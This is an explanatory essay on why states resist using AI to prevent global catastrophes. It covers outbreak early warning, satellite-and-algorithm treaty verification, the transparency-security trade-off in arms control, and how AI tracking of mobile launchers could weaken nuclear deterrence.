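# Why states resist using AI to prevent global catastrophes: security and sovereignty objections

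## What is AI-based prevention of global catastrophes, and what do states object to?

AI-based prevention is the use of artificial intelligence to detect, verify, block or manage threats that could become global catastrophes, such as a nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or an advanced AI system that escapes human control. Some systems are already in use, and researchers have proposed others. Most work well only if states cooperate, or at least do not obstruct them, but states have often rejected comparable monitoring on security or sovereignty grounds.

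A global catastrophic risk is a risk of serious harm to humanity worldwide. The U.S. Congress passed a Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act in 2022, and Title 6 of the U.S. Code now defines the term similarly, as the risk of events grave enough to "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale". Its examples include severe pandemics, nuclear war, asteroid impacts, supervolcanoes, sudden changes to the climate and dangers from emerging technologies. States object mostly to measures against threats that people make or spread, because these measures can require access to sensitive sites such as missile bases, while tracking an asteroid does not.

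### Five uses

Early warning is the most established use. The World Health Organization (WHO) leads Epidemic Intelligence from Open Sources (EIOS), a system that gathers news and other public material in near real time to help health officials spot outbreaks sooner. By the end of 2025, 120 countries and 30 organisations and networks were using it, according to WHO's *Epidemic Intelligence from Open Sources*. An official at the World Organisation for Animal Health credits it with roughly 10 to 15 per cent of all official reports of exceptional animal-health events. However, the EIOS team gave users the second version, which integrates AI, only at the end of September 2025, so the count of 120 countries is weak evidence of how governments regard the AI in the system.

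AI can help with treaty verification, which means checking whether states are keeping their promises about weapons. *Inspections without Inspectors* (Morić and Korda, 2025) shows how this could work for nuclear bombers. A radar satellite sends microwave pulses at an airfield and measures the reflections, even at night or through cloud. Software compares successive passes to find which objects have moved, and an algorithm then sorts the objects into types of aeroplane and helicopter and counts them. The paper demonstrates this with 2020 images of Dyagilevo, an air base in Russia's Ryazan region. New START, the treaty that capped American and Russian strategic nuclear forces until February 2026, counted each nuclear bomber as carrying one warhead, so anyone who could count the bombers could also check the number of warheads the treaty assigned to them.

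Active defence means stopping an attack or an outbreak, or reducing its effects. A military example would be an AI system that guides missile interceptors. In medicine, Pentagon specialists are already using AI to analyse billions of possible changes to antibodies and assess how to respond to new forms of coronavirus, according to UNN's *Trump administration fears that AI could facilitate the creation of biological weapons* (2026), a Ukrainian news agency's retelling of a Washington Post article.

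AI could also advise leaders during a crisis, for instance by estimating the effects of closing a border or waiting another day. The WHO Hub for Pandemic and Epidemic Intelligence in Berlin has built a prototype of a similar tool, the "Decision Support Pandemic Simulator", which it presented alongside the new EIOS (*Launch of EIOS v.2 and the Pandemic Simulator Prototype*, 2025). The prototype illustrates this advisory role, though a simulator need not use AI.

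The most ambitious use, which exists only as proposals, is worldwide enforcement, in which a system watches for a dangerous technology everywhere and can have it stopped. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research group, propose that a coalition led by the United States and China restrict the scale of AI training and dangerous AI research. Verification is central to their proposal because the parties do not trust each other. Such a scheme would count as AI-based prevention if AI did part of the monitoring.

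### The vocabulary of arms control

Verification means collecting and judging evidence on whether parties are keeping an agreement. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Global Risk*, the goal is enough confidence that the treaty partner is meeting its obligations, which can fall short of certainty.

One way to get that confidence is an on-site inspection, in which foreign or international inspectors visit a facility on a state's territory. Under New START, inspectors at a base with deployed weapons could count the missiles or bombers there and check how many warheads were on one of them.

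The other main way is national technical means, a state's own remote monitoring tools, such as satellites. Better tools reduce the number of inspections a treaty needs. The United States and the Soviet Union observed the SALT II arms treaty until 1986 without on-site inspections, although the US Senate never ratified it. Remote monitoring also continued after Russia suspended its part in New START in February 2023, and nearly two years later the State Department could still say with high confidence that Russia had not gone far above the treaty's limits. States guard these tools closely because an image reveals how good the camera is. When President Trump posted a classified satellite picture of a failed Iranian launch in 2019, outside analysts worked out that American satellites could resolve details of 10 centimetres or smaller, about three times finer than most high-resolution commercial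 satellites could.

Arms treaties protected this kind of monitoring by forbidding each side to interfere with the other's satellites. The Aerospace Corporation's *Noninterference with National Technical Means* warned that this formal ban was due to lapse with New START. It was not yet clear what would replace it. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* mentions a possible arrangement to keep to the treaty's central limits, but neither president had agreed to it and nobody had specified whether it would include verification.

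Second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack. Deterrence between nuclear powers depends on it, since a state gains little by striking first if the victim can still hit back. A counterforce attack, which targets an opponent's weapons rather than its cities, threatens this capability. A submarine at sea or a missile on a truck survives such an attack largely because the attacker does not know where it is, so a state may fear a new sensor as much as a new missile.

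AI is dual-use, meaning it has both peaceful and military applications. It is hard to check for inspectors, who are used to counting objects. *Emerging Technology and the Decline of Arms Control Verification*, from the British research institute BISI, lists AI decision-support systems among the things that make compliance harder to check by inspection or data sharing. Inspectors can locate and measure a silo, but software that helps a general choose targets may look much like software that helps a relief agency route trucks.

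Sovereignty is a state's claim to final authority over its territory, institutions and decisions. States on both sides of the argument about AI appeal to it. In 2025, the United States told the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee that AI governance must respect national sovereignty, and gave this as a reason to keep the UN out of it. Tao and Sun (2026), in *China calls for equal AI sovereignty via position paper to UN*, reported for the Chinese state newspaper Global Times that China had called for equal "AI sovereignty" in a paper submitted to a UN meeting in July 2026. Yet China has also backed talks within the UN on an international institution to govern AI. An appeal to sovereignty alone is therefore a poor guide to what a government will refuse.

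### Four objections

States' resistance comes down to four objections, though a government will often raise several at once.

The most serious objection is that these systems could weaken nuclear forces. A system that can find every launcher to count it also produces something close to a target list, and a defence that can stop a first strike might also stop a retaliatory one. Russia has come closest to stating this objection publicly. When President Putin suspended Russian participation in New START in 2023, he accused the United States of seeking Russia's strategic defeat while "they keep trying to get to our nuclear facilities". He was speaking about human inspectors, during the war in Ukraine. His remark shows that a nuclear power will publicly link inspection with attack, but it is weaker evidence that fear of exposure motivated him.

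The algorithm that Morić and Korda describe could also expose conventional forces. It classifies helicopters and other aircraft on the field as well as nuclear bombers, and its change detection shows which of them have moved. A state that agreed to a count of its bombers might thereby reveal the daily routine of forces that the treaty never covered. This is an inference from how the method works; Russia is not known to have complained about this algorithm.

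States that object to surveillance fear that a monitoring system is really for spying, either on their secrets or on their people. In July 2025 the United States rejected amendments to the International Health Regulations, the WHO rules on how countries prepare for and report outbreaks. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary, said in a video that the new rules laid the groundwork for "global medical surveillance of every human being". For *RFK Jr., HHS Wrong About WHO Power Under Updated Global Health Regulations* (2025), FactCheck.org put his claims to specialists in global health law. Ayelet Berman, of the National University of Singapore, answered that the rules contain no centralised medical database and no global health IDs. They allow digital vaccination certificates, and states may keep using paper.

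The same episode is the clearest recent case of the fourth objection, interference, in which a state complains that outsiders would gain a say in decisions that belong to it. In a joint statement published by HHS, the US health department, Kennedy and Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the amendments risked "unwarranted interference with our national sovereign right to make health policy". The United States had itself proposed 13 amendments in 2022, under an earlier administration, to make the detection and reporting of outbreaks clearer. The lawyers disputed the claim of interference too. WHO can only recommend measures, the regulations define its recommendations as non-binding, and their text affirms each state's sovereign right to make its own health laws. Berman conceded that a government that ignores a recommendation may face international scrutiny and political backlash. That pressure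 is real, but it falls far short of the power to "order" lockdowns that the health department had described. A state can therefore stay out of a system while objecting to powers the system does not have.

The table lists the objections states are most likely to raise against each use. The pairings are based partly on cases like these and partly on inference from what each system would have to observe or do.

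| Use | Likely objections | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Surveillance, interference | Health data may leave the country, and an alarm brings outside pressure |
| Treaty verification | Harm to nuclear and conventional forces, surveillance | Proof of compliance can help an attacker choose targets |
| Active defence | Harm to nuclear forces | A shield may stop retaliation as well as attack |
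| Advice to leaders | Interference, harm to nuclear forces | An outside system may sway a decision, or reveal how leaders would make it |
| Worldwide enforcement | All four | Monitors need access everywhere and the power to stop what they find |

Within each row, states' objections also depend heavily on how a system is designed. EIOS uses information that is already public and doesn't require governments to let anyone into the country, which is probably partly why so many countries use it. States would be more reluctant to accept a warning system that needed hospital records.

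### Using AI for prevention and regulating AI

Most of what governments have said about AI and catastrophe concerns regulating AI as a source of danger, with rules that apply to its developers. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion piece from a Geneva security-policy centre, is representative of that agenda. It names four dangers (cyberattack, biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and systems that their operators cannot control) and finds several governments converging on similar tools: extra scrutiny for models whose training takes more than about 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, tests before release, and reports of serious incidents within about 72 hours. These measures don't require anyone to use AI to prevent catastrophes, for example by monitoring air bases or viruses.

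A government can support using AI to prevent global catastrophes and still reject global governance of AI, as the United States has done. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), the White House's science and technology director said, "We totally reject global governance of AI." President Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders in November 2026 that the United States opposes any "globalist regulation" of the technology, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026). Yet in September 2025 Trump had proposed that AI should help verify the ban on biological weapons, a proposal that Malone News' *The Invisible Inspectors*, a partisan newsletter essay, welcomes.

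If the feared catastrophe is an AI system beyond human control, then monitoring who is training which systems, and on how many chips, both regulates AI and helps prevent the catastrophe. The agreement that Scher and colleagues propose is an example, so a state's statement against global governance of AI is evidence of how it might view such a scheme.

Wasil and Durgin (2024), in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, collected public statements by officials and leading experts in both countries. They say their search was not systematic, and it could not cover private discussions. The statements discuss how dangerous advanced AI might become and how countries should cooperate to govern it, but do not assess AI as a tool for verifying treaties or detecting outbreaks. Later diplomacy has not filled this gap. A UN committee adopted a Russian resolution on AI in November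 2026 by 79 votes to 57, with 42 abstentions, but the text expressly excludes military uses, according to *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026) from the Russian technology news site CNews.

A state may also refuse because it doubts the danger, a reason that fits none of the four objections. *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that Kratsios called existential risk an "ideological fixation". A government that thinks this way about a threat has little reason to give up any secrecy or autonomy to prevent it.

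Direct evidence on how states view AI-based prevention is thin, so most of the argument has to rely on comparable cases without AI, chiefly arms inspections and health rules. These cases can show what kind of access a state refused and what reason it gave, but not how AI would change its position. AI could increase resistance by detecting more, or reduce it by replacing foreign inspectors. For example, Putin suspended a treaty that let American inspectors into Russian bases. Morić and Korda conclude that Moscow would find an agreement based on satellites and algorithms easier to accept, which is a reasonable inference, but Russia has not said so.

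## How can a system that catches violations expose a country's armed forces?

AI could make states more or less willing to accept monitoring, depending largely on what a system reveals besides violations. Inspectors who visit a naval base to look for banned missiles also see its guard posts and the ships under repair, and a satellite used to look for the missiles also photographs everything around them. Monitoring good enough to prove compliance may therefore reveal enough to help an attacker, a problem known as the transparency-security trade-off.

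The political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this trade-off is the main obstacle to arms control. The world spent about $2.7 trillion on its armed forces in 2016, and rivals could save much of that money by negotiating the outcome that their arms race would produce anyway. A state can prove that it isn't cheating by letting its rival inspect its forces, so the usual explanation for the lack of agreements, that each side fears the other will cheat in secret, leaves open why states so often refuse inspections.

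### The condition for a deal

The model has two players, a state that might arm and a rival that monitors it. They bargain over repeated rounds about something both want, such as territory. In each round the monitoring state either offers a division or takes a costly step, such as an invasion, sanctions or an arms build-up of its own. If it makes an offer, the other state decides whether to open itself to monitoring, whether to accept the offer, and whether to pay for a secret attempt to arm, which may not succeed.

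The monitoring state can always use spies and satellites. Openness adds inspectors, overflights or declarations, which make secret violations easier to detect. But openness can also improve the monitoring state's prospects in a war or an arms race, because inspectors may recruit agents, choose targets or notice weaknesses.

In a deal, one state refrains from arming and the other rewards it with better offers. The deal has to meet a transparency requirement: monitors must be likely enough to catch cheating that cheating doesn't pay. In simplified notation, the condition is:

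δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

Here τ is the chance of detecting an attempt that has not yet succeeded, λ is the chance that an attempt succeeds within one round, and k is the cost of an attempt. G is how much better off the state would be with the new weapons than under punishment for cheating. S is what the two sides together gain by keeping the deal, and δ, a number below one, discounts the future. The left-hand side is what a state stands to lose by cheating, and the right-hand side is what it can expect to gain. The bracket contains both λ and τ because cheating comes to light either when monitors detect it or when it succeeds and everyone learns of the new weapons. The more a forbidden weapon would shift the balance of power, the higher τ must be to deter cheating.

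The deal must also keep the arming state secure, which limits how much monitoring it can accept. If openness gives the monitoring state too large an advantage, that state will do better by attacking or building up its own forces than by keeping the deal. The arming state can foresee this and will refuse to be that open. A deal with inspections is therefore possible only if the least monitoring that deters cheating is also safe for the arming state. If spies and satellites alone can deter cheating, the two states can agree without inspections and avoid the trade-off.

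A deal can fail even when both sides would gain from it, because the monitoring state cannot credibly promise not to exploit what it learns. Coe and Vaynman show that without this problem some deal would always be possible, however great the temptation to cheat, because the arming state could open itself completely. Its rival could then respond to cheating at least as well as it could without a deal.

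### An illustration with invented numbers

Suppose Country A wants to check that Country B has no more than 500 rocket launchers. B would gain 4 units of value by cheating undetected and lose 1 if A caught it. If the chance of detection is p, B expects no net gain from cheating when 4(1 − p) ≤ p, so A needs at least an 80 per cent chance of detecting cheating to deter it.

Suppose a deal between states A and B lets inspectors visit B's launcher depots. B's air-defence batteries stand near the depots, so the inspectors will locate some of them. Keeping the deal is worth 10 units to A. Attacking B is worth 6 units, plus 1 for every 5 per cent of the batteries that monitoring lets A locate. If A can locate more than 20 per cent, attacking is worth more to A than keeping the deal, so B will not tolerate monitoring that exposes more than 20 per cent of its batteries.

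| Monitoring | Chance of catching a violation | B's batteries that A locates |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites alone | 40% | 0% |
| Satellites and visits to declared depots | 65% | 10% |
| Satellites and short-notice visits to any depot | 85% | 30% |
| Satellites and visits anywhere | 97% | 60% |

No option satisfies both countries. Visits to declared depots are safe enough for B but catch too few violations for A. Short-notice visits catch enough violations but reveal too many of B's batteries. If B kept its batteries further away, so that short-notice visits located only 15 per cent of them, the two countries could reach a deal.

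### What happened in three arms races

Between the world wars, the great powers capped their large warships but never agreed limits on armies or air forces. A battleship takes years to build in a yard that spies and reporters can watch, so the Washington and London naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 needed no inspectors. Limits on aircraft would have needed them, because a factory that makes airliners can quickly switch to military production. The British Admiralty objected that inspectors might discover how low some stocks of war material had fallen. It worried about friends as well as enemies, because if France learned of this "bareness of the cupboard", it might stop trusting Britain's promise to defend it against Germany. American officials feared that Japan would learn too much about the defences of the Philippines.

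Inspections were workable. Britain and France both thought the ones the Allies had imposed on defeated Germany had been effective, but Germany had little choice about what it exposed. This case is probably the best evidence for the theory, because the same governments treated ships and aircraft differently in the same period, and their internal papers record why.

Both superpowers recognised the problem early in the Cold War. In a 1951 estimate, the CIA observed that more thorough inspections would make it harder for the Soviet Union to hide its forces but would also put more American secrets at risk. In an online appendix to their article, Coe and Vaynman compare two attempts to limit long-range weapons. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on missiles and bombers, with extensive inspections on each side's territory, but the talks failed. SALT I, signed in 1972, succeeded without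 inspections because reconnaissance satellites had improved. The agreement limited launchers because satellites could count them more reliably than they could count missiles.

The comparison fits the theory but doesn't isolate the effect of better satellites. The Soviet Union also had reason to reject the freeze because it would have left the Soviets with fewer weapons than the United States. By the early 1970s, Soviet military missiles had moved into silos while space rockets still launched from open pads, which made the two easier to tell apart.

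The INF Treaty of 1987, which eliminated American and Soviet land-based missiles of intermediate range, included inspections. The United States first demanded access "anytime, anywhere", then realised that it could not safely grant the same access to the Soviets. Officials nicknamed this the "Fruit Loops" proposal, because it would have let Soviet inspectors into a cereal factory. The eventual solution was much narrower. One Soviet plant made both the banned SS-20 and the permitted SS-25, whose first stages were identical. American engineers devised a sensor for the factory exit that could tell the missiles apart by their second stages without anyone opening the canisters. The Soviets later complained that the device was collecting images several centimetres larger than the treaty allowed.

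Soviet leaders had also changed their minds about how dangerous inspection was. When the Politburo discussed inspections of conventional forces in 1986, Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, the head of the General Staff, warned that foreigners would "see all that shame", meaning the disorganised state of Soviet divisions in Europe. The political leaders outvoted him because they had decided that inspections would embarrass the generals more than they would weaken the country. Coe and Vaynman treat this as the trade-off becoming mild. This reading is fair but makes the theory harder to test, because how severe a trade-off looks depends partly on who is in charge.

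In Iraq, inspections threatened the ruler more than the army. Saddam Hussein's government had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, planning to resume them once sanctions ended, but it still obstructed inspectors. Coe and Vaynman, using evidence assembled by Gregory Koblentz, argue that it did so because Saddam feared being overthrown. The CIA had penetrated inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. Saddam's palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them, and the office responsible for hiding the weapons programmes also handled his personal security. Almost all the visits that Iraq obstructed were to such sites, and senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons.

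Coe and Vaynman conclude that the 2003 Iraq War would not have happened without the trade-off, but their evidence doesn't fully support this. The United States was trying to remove Saddam as well as disarm him, so proof that he had disarmed might not have prevented the war.

The arms races in these three settings account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. This share shows how much the cases matter, but it is not an estimate of how much spending the trade-off caused. The theory also does little to explain why rivals enter negotiations. In *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, Weisiger (2024) examines the end of Cold War arms control by asking that question, which better sensors alone would not resolve.

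### How AI moves both limits

Vaynman (2021) later applied the theory to new technology in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, which considers how a technology changes three things: what a state can observe without its rival's consent, how far the inspected state can control what inspectors collect, and how easily either side can conceal things.

AI is most helpful where a state already has more data than its analysts can examine. Software that searches satellite images can help a state that has found a base to spot the vehicles beside it, and then to notice that they usually arrive on Mondays. In the illustration above, if better analysis raised the detection rate of satellites alone from 40 to 82 per cent, A and B could make a deal without any visits.

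AI is much less reassuring inside an inspection. The host state needs what Vaynman calls "demonstrable control", the ability to limit what the other side collects and confirm that the limit is being kept. The host can choose a human inspector's route and confiscate her notes, but it can't stop her turning her head or check what she remembers. A fixed camera gives the host more control, because both sides can agree where it points and how sharp its pictures are. But the host may not know what an AI system can infer from a picture, and the system's owner won't want to explain, since the same algorithm may have other military uses. Even the owner may not fully understand how a neural network reaches its results.

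The host also has to worry about how the data is used afterwards, because AI can combine individually harmless details into military intelligence. For example, a treaty might let inspectors record deliveries at an ammunition plant. The record would contain nothing about any army unit. But if the other side combined it with satellite images of railway sidings, the plant's job advertisements and soldiers' social media posts, software might estimate how many shells the plant makes, which units receive them and how long those units could keep firing.

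Vaynman argues that this possibility makes it harder for a state to judge how much an inspection could harm its security. A state once had a good idea of what it needed to hide, but it can no longer be sure which details matter. In the illustration, visits to declared depots might come to reveal 25 per cent of B's batteries instead of 10 per cent, even though the inspectors see exactly what they saw before. A government signing a ten-year treaty would therefore have to guess what its rival's software could extract from the same visits in the tenth year. Vaynman describes no actual case of a state exploiting treaty data in this way, but fear of it could be enough to prevent a deal.

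AI can also help a state hide violations, which leads its rival to demand more access. At a 2019 event, Hava Siegelmann of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, described how an adversary might make a tank look like a delivery truck to detection software. States can also fabricate satellite images. An official at the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency said that year that analysts could detect such fakes, but only through slow, costly work that required additional images. Even a few days' delay could matter for an agreement on troop deployments or exercises. The same tricks could make monitoring safer to accept by protecting secrets that a treaty doesn't cover. But Vaynman thinks they would help violators more.

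She concludes that small satellites will make agreements more likely and that AI, on balance, will make them less likely. Her conclusion rests on argument rather than measurement, and she calls for research to measure these effects more precisely.

Errors make the problem worse, because false alarms would give the monitoring state a reason to request more visits, and each visit could expose something else. Vaynman warns that image-recognition systems can swing between very high and very low accuracy and fail in ways their designers did not foresee. Her examples date from 2021 or earlier and are a poor guide to how often current systems fail, but even a low error rate can produce many false alarms. Suppose software examines 10,000 vehicles, of which 20 are banned launchers. If it recognises 90 per cent of the launchers and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the other vehicles, it will produce 18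 correct alarms and about 100 false ones. Coe and Vaynman's basic model leaves out false alarms, but they acknowledge that a high rate would make a deal harder to sustain, because a state might be punished even though it had complied.

The trade-off is especially severe if a treaty limits military AI itself. Military software can look much like civilian software, so inspectors might have to examine a system's inner workings to learn its purpose. If the armed forces used similar software in many weapons, one inspection could reveal weaknesses in all of them. In 1984, the Reagan administration described similar problems with a comprehensive ban on anti-satellite weapons. It told Congress that it could not verify such a ban, because some systems built for other purposes could also attack satellites, and that inspections might disclose too much about American space systems.

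### What conventional forces could reveal

For conventional forces, the number of weapons is often less sensitive than their condition and how they are used day to day. The interwar powers could count battleships without learning much else, but software that monitored a port every day might also estimate how long each ship spends under repair and how many could sail at short notice. Checking a limit on fleet size does not require that information.

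Counting aircraft raises a similar problem, since the method Morić and Korda propose for counting bombers also detects other aircraft on the airfield. States have worried about overhead inspection even when people did it under agreed rules. The Open Skies Treaty allowed its members to fly over one another's territory with approved sensors, and the United States withdrew in November 2020. One prominent complaint was that Russia was using the flights to gather intelligence, including on American critical infrastructure. Vaynman thinks drones would be harder to accept, because they can easily change course and their owner could not prove that they had kept to the agreed route without revealing how the drones work.

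An attacker wants to know where air-defence batteries are and how their radars perform. A mobile battery can move after an inspection, but a weakness in its radar remains until engineers fix it, so revealing technical details may do more lasting damage. During the INF negotiations, Americans worried that Soviet inspectors would learn about advanced radar and stealth technology, neither of which the treaty limited.

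AI is well suited to monitoring troop movements because armies repeat them. Software needs many examples to learn from, and a brigade that trains every spring provides them. A treaty that required states to announce exercises would supply more, with dates and places that the monitoring state could match with its own images. This would reassure neighbours who feared a surprise attack, but it would also show the monitoring state what normal activity looks like and so help it recognise when the other army was unprepared. The 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe limited this kind of exposure by restricting when and where inspectors could go.

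Arms production may be the hardest area to open to inspectors, because factories and depots reveal how long a country could fight, which is what the Admiralty wanted to hide. The United States faced the same difficulty in 1984 during talks on banning chemical weapons. The Office of the Secretary of Defense supported unimpeded inspection of all military and government-owned facilities. According to a CIA document cited by Coe and Vaynman, the State Department, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the intelligence agencies objected that any treaty member could then enter a sensitive American site unrelated to chemical weapons by filing a complaint.

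### When AI makes monitoring less threatening

AI most clearly reduces a country's exposure when it replaces on-site inspections. If it can find violations in satellite images that another state already collects, the inspected state doesn't have to let inspectors in. This supports Morić and Korda's view that Russia would prefer satellites and algorithms to American inspectors. It is also compatible with Vaynman's pessimism, which mainly concerns AI in inspections that need the host's consent.

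Even satellite monitoring can expose a country's forces. Arms treaties have often forbidden states to hide the weapons they limit from satellites, and a state that leaves its launchers in the open to comply is easier to study than one that covers them. Better software lets an adversary learn more from those exposed launchers. The treaty can therefore add to the exposure, although Vaynman argues that using satellites to verify it creates no new threat because states would be watching by satellite anyway.

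AI can also help if it reports only what inspectors need to check the treaty, as the INF sensor did without AI. A camera at a factory gate could count banned vehicles and discard the pictures. The inspected state would still have to believe that the camera discarded them, so Vaynman suggests that rivals develop such tools together from the start. In the illustration, a trusted tool might let A keep its 85 per cent chance of detection while revealing only 12 per cent of B's batteries, which both countries could accept.

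A state that makes weapons parts with 3D printers could show inspectors selected production files instead of its whole factory. But even a narrow disclosure can help an enemy, because a list of replacement parts may reveal which weapons keep breaking down.

How much a monitoring system exposes depends as much on where its sensors are as on its software. Coe and Vaynman point out that the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran provided for close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but not of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested high explosives. Inspectors at a civilian reactor learn little about a country's armed forces, whereas inspectors at a military base might gather information for a later attack. AI would do little to reduce that risk if the monitoring state still had to put its sensors inside the base.

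Vaynman suspects that treaties may keep relying on cameras and human observers. These are not especially good at detecting violations, but both sides understand what they can reveal besides violations.

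## How could AI-based prevention weaken a nuclear deterrent?

The trade-off between transparency and security is most severe for nuclear weapons that survive by hiding. Missiles in concrete silos stay at known locations, and modern warheads are accurate enough to destroy them. The nuclear powers therefore also put missiles on submarines, and Russia and China put some on trucks.

A country with such missiles might object even to a system meant to prevent war. Suppose an international centre uses AI to watch missile bases and warn the world if someone seems to be preparing an attack. When launchers leave their garrison, the centre has to judge whether the crews are training, scattering because they feel threatened, or getting ready to fire. To do that, it must track the launchers. The country would have to trust that their positions would never reach an enemy, even in wartime.

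If that trust failed, the centre could make war more likely. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) describes a stable situation as one in which neither side feels pressure to strike first, even during a crisis. A government that expects to lose its missiles in the first hour of a war feels that pressure.

### From detection to strike

To destroy a mobile launcher, an attacker has to detect it, track it, choose an aim point and hit it before it moves away. AI helps at each step, though not equally.

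Detection means recognising the launcher in an image or a signal. Software can search more satellite images than analysts can, and it can check an unclear image against radar or radio signals from the same place. In *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (2018), written for the American research organisation RAND, Geist and Lohn still considered the necessary target recognition and merging of sensor data forbiddingly difficult. Machine vision has improved a great deal since then, so their judgement is now mainly of historical interest.

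Tracking is harder because a launcher can drive away between two satellite passes. Drones could watch it for longer, and Horowitz describes how algorithms might combine drone images with other intelligence quickly enough to follow launchers in near real time. AI could also fill gaps in coverage by predicting where a launcher will go. American planners tried something similar during the Cold War, studying Soviet missile movements to narrow the area they would have to bomb. At sea, an attacker could place sensors in narrow passages, such as the waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, and use software to pick out a submarine's sound.

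Targeting turns a launcher's position into an order for a particular weapon. Faster planning helps because the position soon goes out of date. In the late 1980s, the United States explored automating targeting with the Survivable Adaptive Planning Experiment. Its software applied rules drawn from human experts and was meant to turn reconnaissance data into nuclear target plans for B-2 bomber crews.

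AI helps least with the strike itself, since a missile still needs time to arrive. In ten minutes, a launcher driving at 30 kilometres an hour can travel 5 kilometres, so if it can drive in any direction, it could be anywhere in an area of nearly 80 square kilometres. If the missile takes only five minutes, the area shrinks to about 20 square kilometres. Geist and Lohn report that, in RAND's model, an attacker firing from a submarine ten minutes away would need three 475-kiloton warheads, or five 100-kiloton ones, to cover a single launcher. One or two nuclear cruise missiles would be enough from close by, and even conventional weapons might be enough from a few minutes away.

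The last possibility is particularly worrying for the threatened country because a rival could threaten a conventional strike much more believably than a nuclear one. It also gives the country other warning signs to look for, such as missiles moving close to its borders. Geist and Lohn suggest that states could agree to keep such weapons a certain distance from each other's launchers, which would limit the danger without restricting AI.

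### How many launchers would survive?

A simple calculation shows how much better tracking could matter. Suppose a country has 100 mobile launchers with one missile each, and an attacker has a 90 per cent chance of destroying any launcher it locates. If N is the number of launchers, L the share located and K the chance of destroying a located launcher, the average number of survivors is:

N(1 − L × K)

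If the attacker locates half of the country's 100 launchers, it destroys 45 and 55 survive. If it locates 90 per cent, it destroys 81 and 19 survive. The country fires all its surviving missiles, and the attacker's missile defence stops half of them. In the last column, the attacker instead has 40 interceptors, each of which stops one missile.

| Launchers located | Launchers that survive | Missiles that get through if defences stop half | Missiles that get through 40 perfect interceptors |
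|---|---|---|---|
| No first strike | 100 | 50 | 60 |
| 50% | 55 | 27.5 | 15 |
| 90% | 19 | 9.5 | 0 |

The last column shows why even a small missile defence can alarm a nuclear power. Forty interceptors would do little against a full attack of 100 missiles, but they could stop every missile that survived a successful first strike. Pimpale, an American writer on AI, similarly argues in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that missile defence would let an attacker tolerate an imperfect first strike.

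All these figures are averages, but an attacker would care about the worst case. A location rate of 90 per cent could mean that the software finds about 90 launchers every time, or that it finds all of them nine times in ten and none the tenth time, because the defender has discovered a trick that fools it. The average number of survivors is 19 in both cases, but in the second the attacker has a one-in-ten chance of facing all 100 missiles. Even a very good system would not guarantee success. If an attacker located 99 per cent of the launchers, destroyed 99 per cent of those, and each result was independent of the others, it would have only about a 13 per cent chance of destroying all 100.

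A few surviving warheads may be enough to deter an attack, since each could destroy much of a city. But the threatened country can't be sure how many its rival would risk facing, or what share of its launchers the rival can locate. If the true share is 50 per cent but its generals believe it is 90, they will plan for 19 survivors. To be sure of 55, the number that would survive at the true rate, they would need about 290 launchers instead of 100. This is why Geist and Lohn argue that AI needs only to seem capable of tracking launchers to be destabilising, and that a system that nearly works might be more dangerous than one that does.

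### Could an attacker really find everything?

The modern dispute began with *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017), in which the political scientists Lieber and Press argued that technology was making it harder for states to hide and protect their arsenals. Their Belfer Center policy brief, *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, describes three ways to keep nuclear weapons safe: hardening them, concealing them and building many of them. They calculate that an American warhead launched from a submarine had about a 9 per cent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985, and about a 90 per cent chance by the time they wrote. Better navigation and guidance produced that improvement, so it is weak evidence about the effect of AI.

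Lieber and Press's evidence about concealment is less precise. American-led forces had great trouble finding Iraq's mobile missiles in 1991. Lieber and Press list radar satellites, drones and ground sensors that have since made the task easier, but they still call it a major challenge. Their best historical example is from the Cold War, when the United States at times followed every Soviet missile submarine on patrol. Submarines can therefore be vulnerable even without AI, at least if they are noisy and the pursuer is skilled. Snyder and Pelopidas (2019) replied in *Correspondence* that the article gave no technically valid reason to think America's own missile submarines were becoming vulnerable. That objection leaves open how well weaker navies could hide theirs.

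Experts also disagreed at workshops that RAND held in 2017. One group, mostly nuclear specialists, concluded that AI could let a state track and target its rival's retaliatory forces. Another group, which included a leading expert on neural networks that generate convincing fakes, thought that states could use such techniques to fool the tracking software, because most machine-learning systems are vulnerable to this kind of manipulation.

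Geist developed the case for deception in a 2023 book, *Deterrence under uncertainty*. In a review of the book, *More Data Is Not the Answer*, the Stanford security scholar Lin (2025) gives two reasons why more sensors may not reveal everything. First, some of the data will be wrong, perhaps because an enemy planted it, and the data alone can't show which parts to ignore. Second, many different arrangements of forces could fit the same sensor readings. Extra data rules some of them out, but the computing needed to check them all can grow faster than the available computing power, so the answer may come too late, after the launchers have moved.

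Lin weakens the argument from computing by pointing out that it applies to the worst case, which a commander may never face, and that a commander may need only an approximate answer. The argument from deception is more convincing because a country can test decoys and jamming against its own launchers before a war, while the attacker has to guess what it will meet. Geist thinks AI could help the hider more than the seeker through what he calls "fog-of-war machines". Karadeniz (2025), in another review of *Deterrence under Uncertainty*, describes these as deception systems that combine AI-generated fakes with false signals and misleading radar returns.

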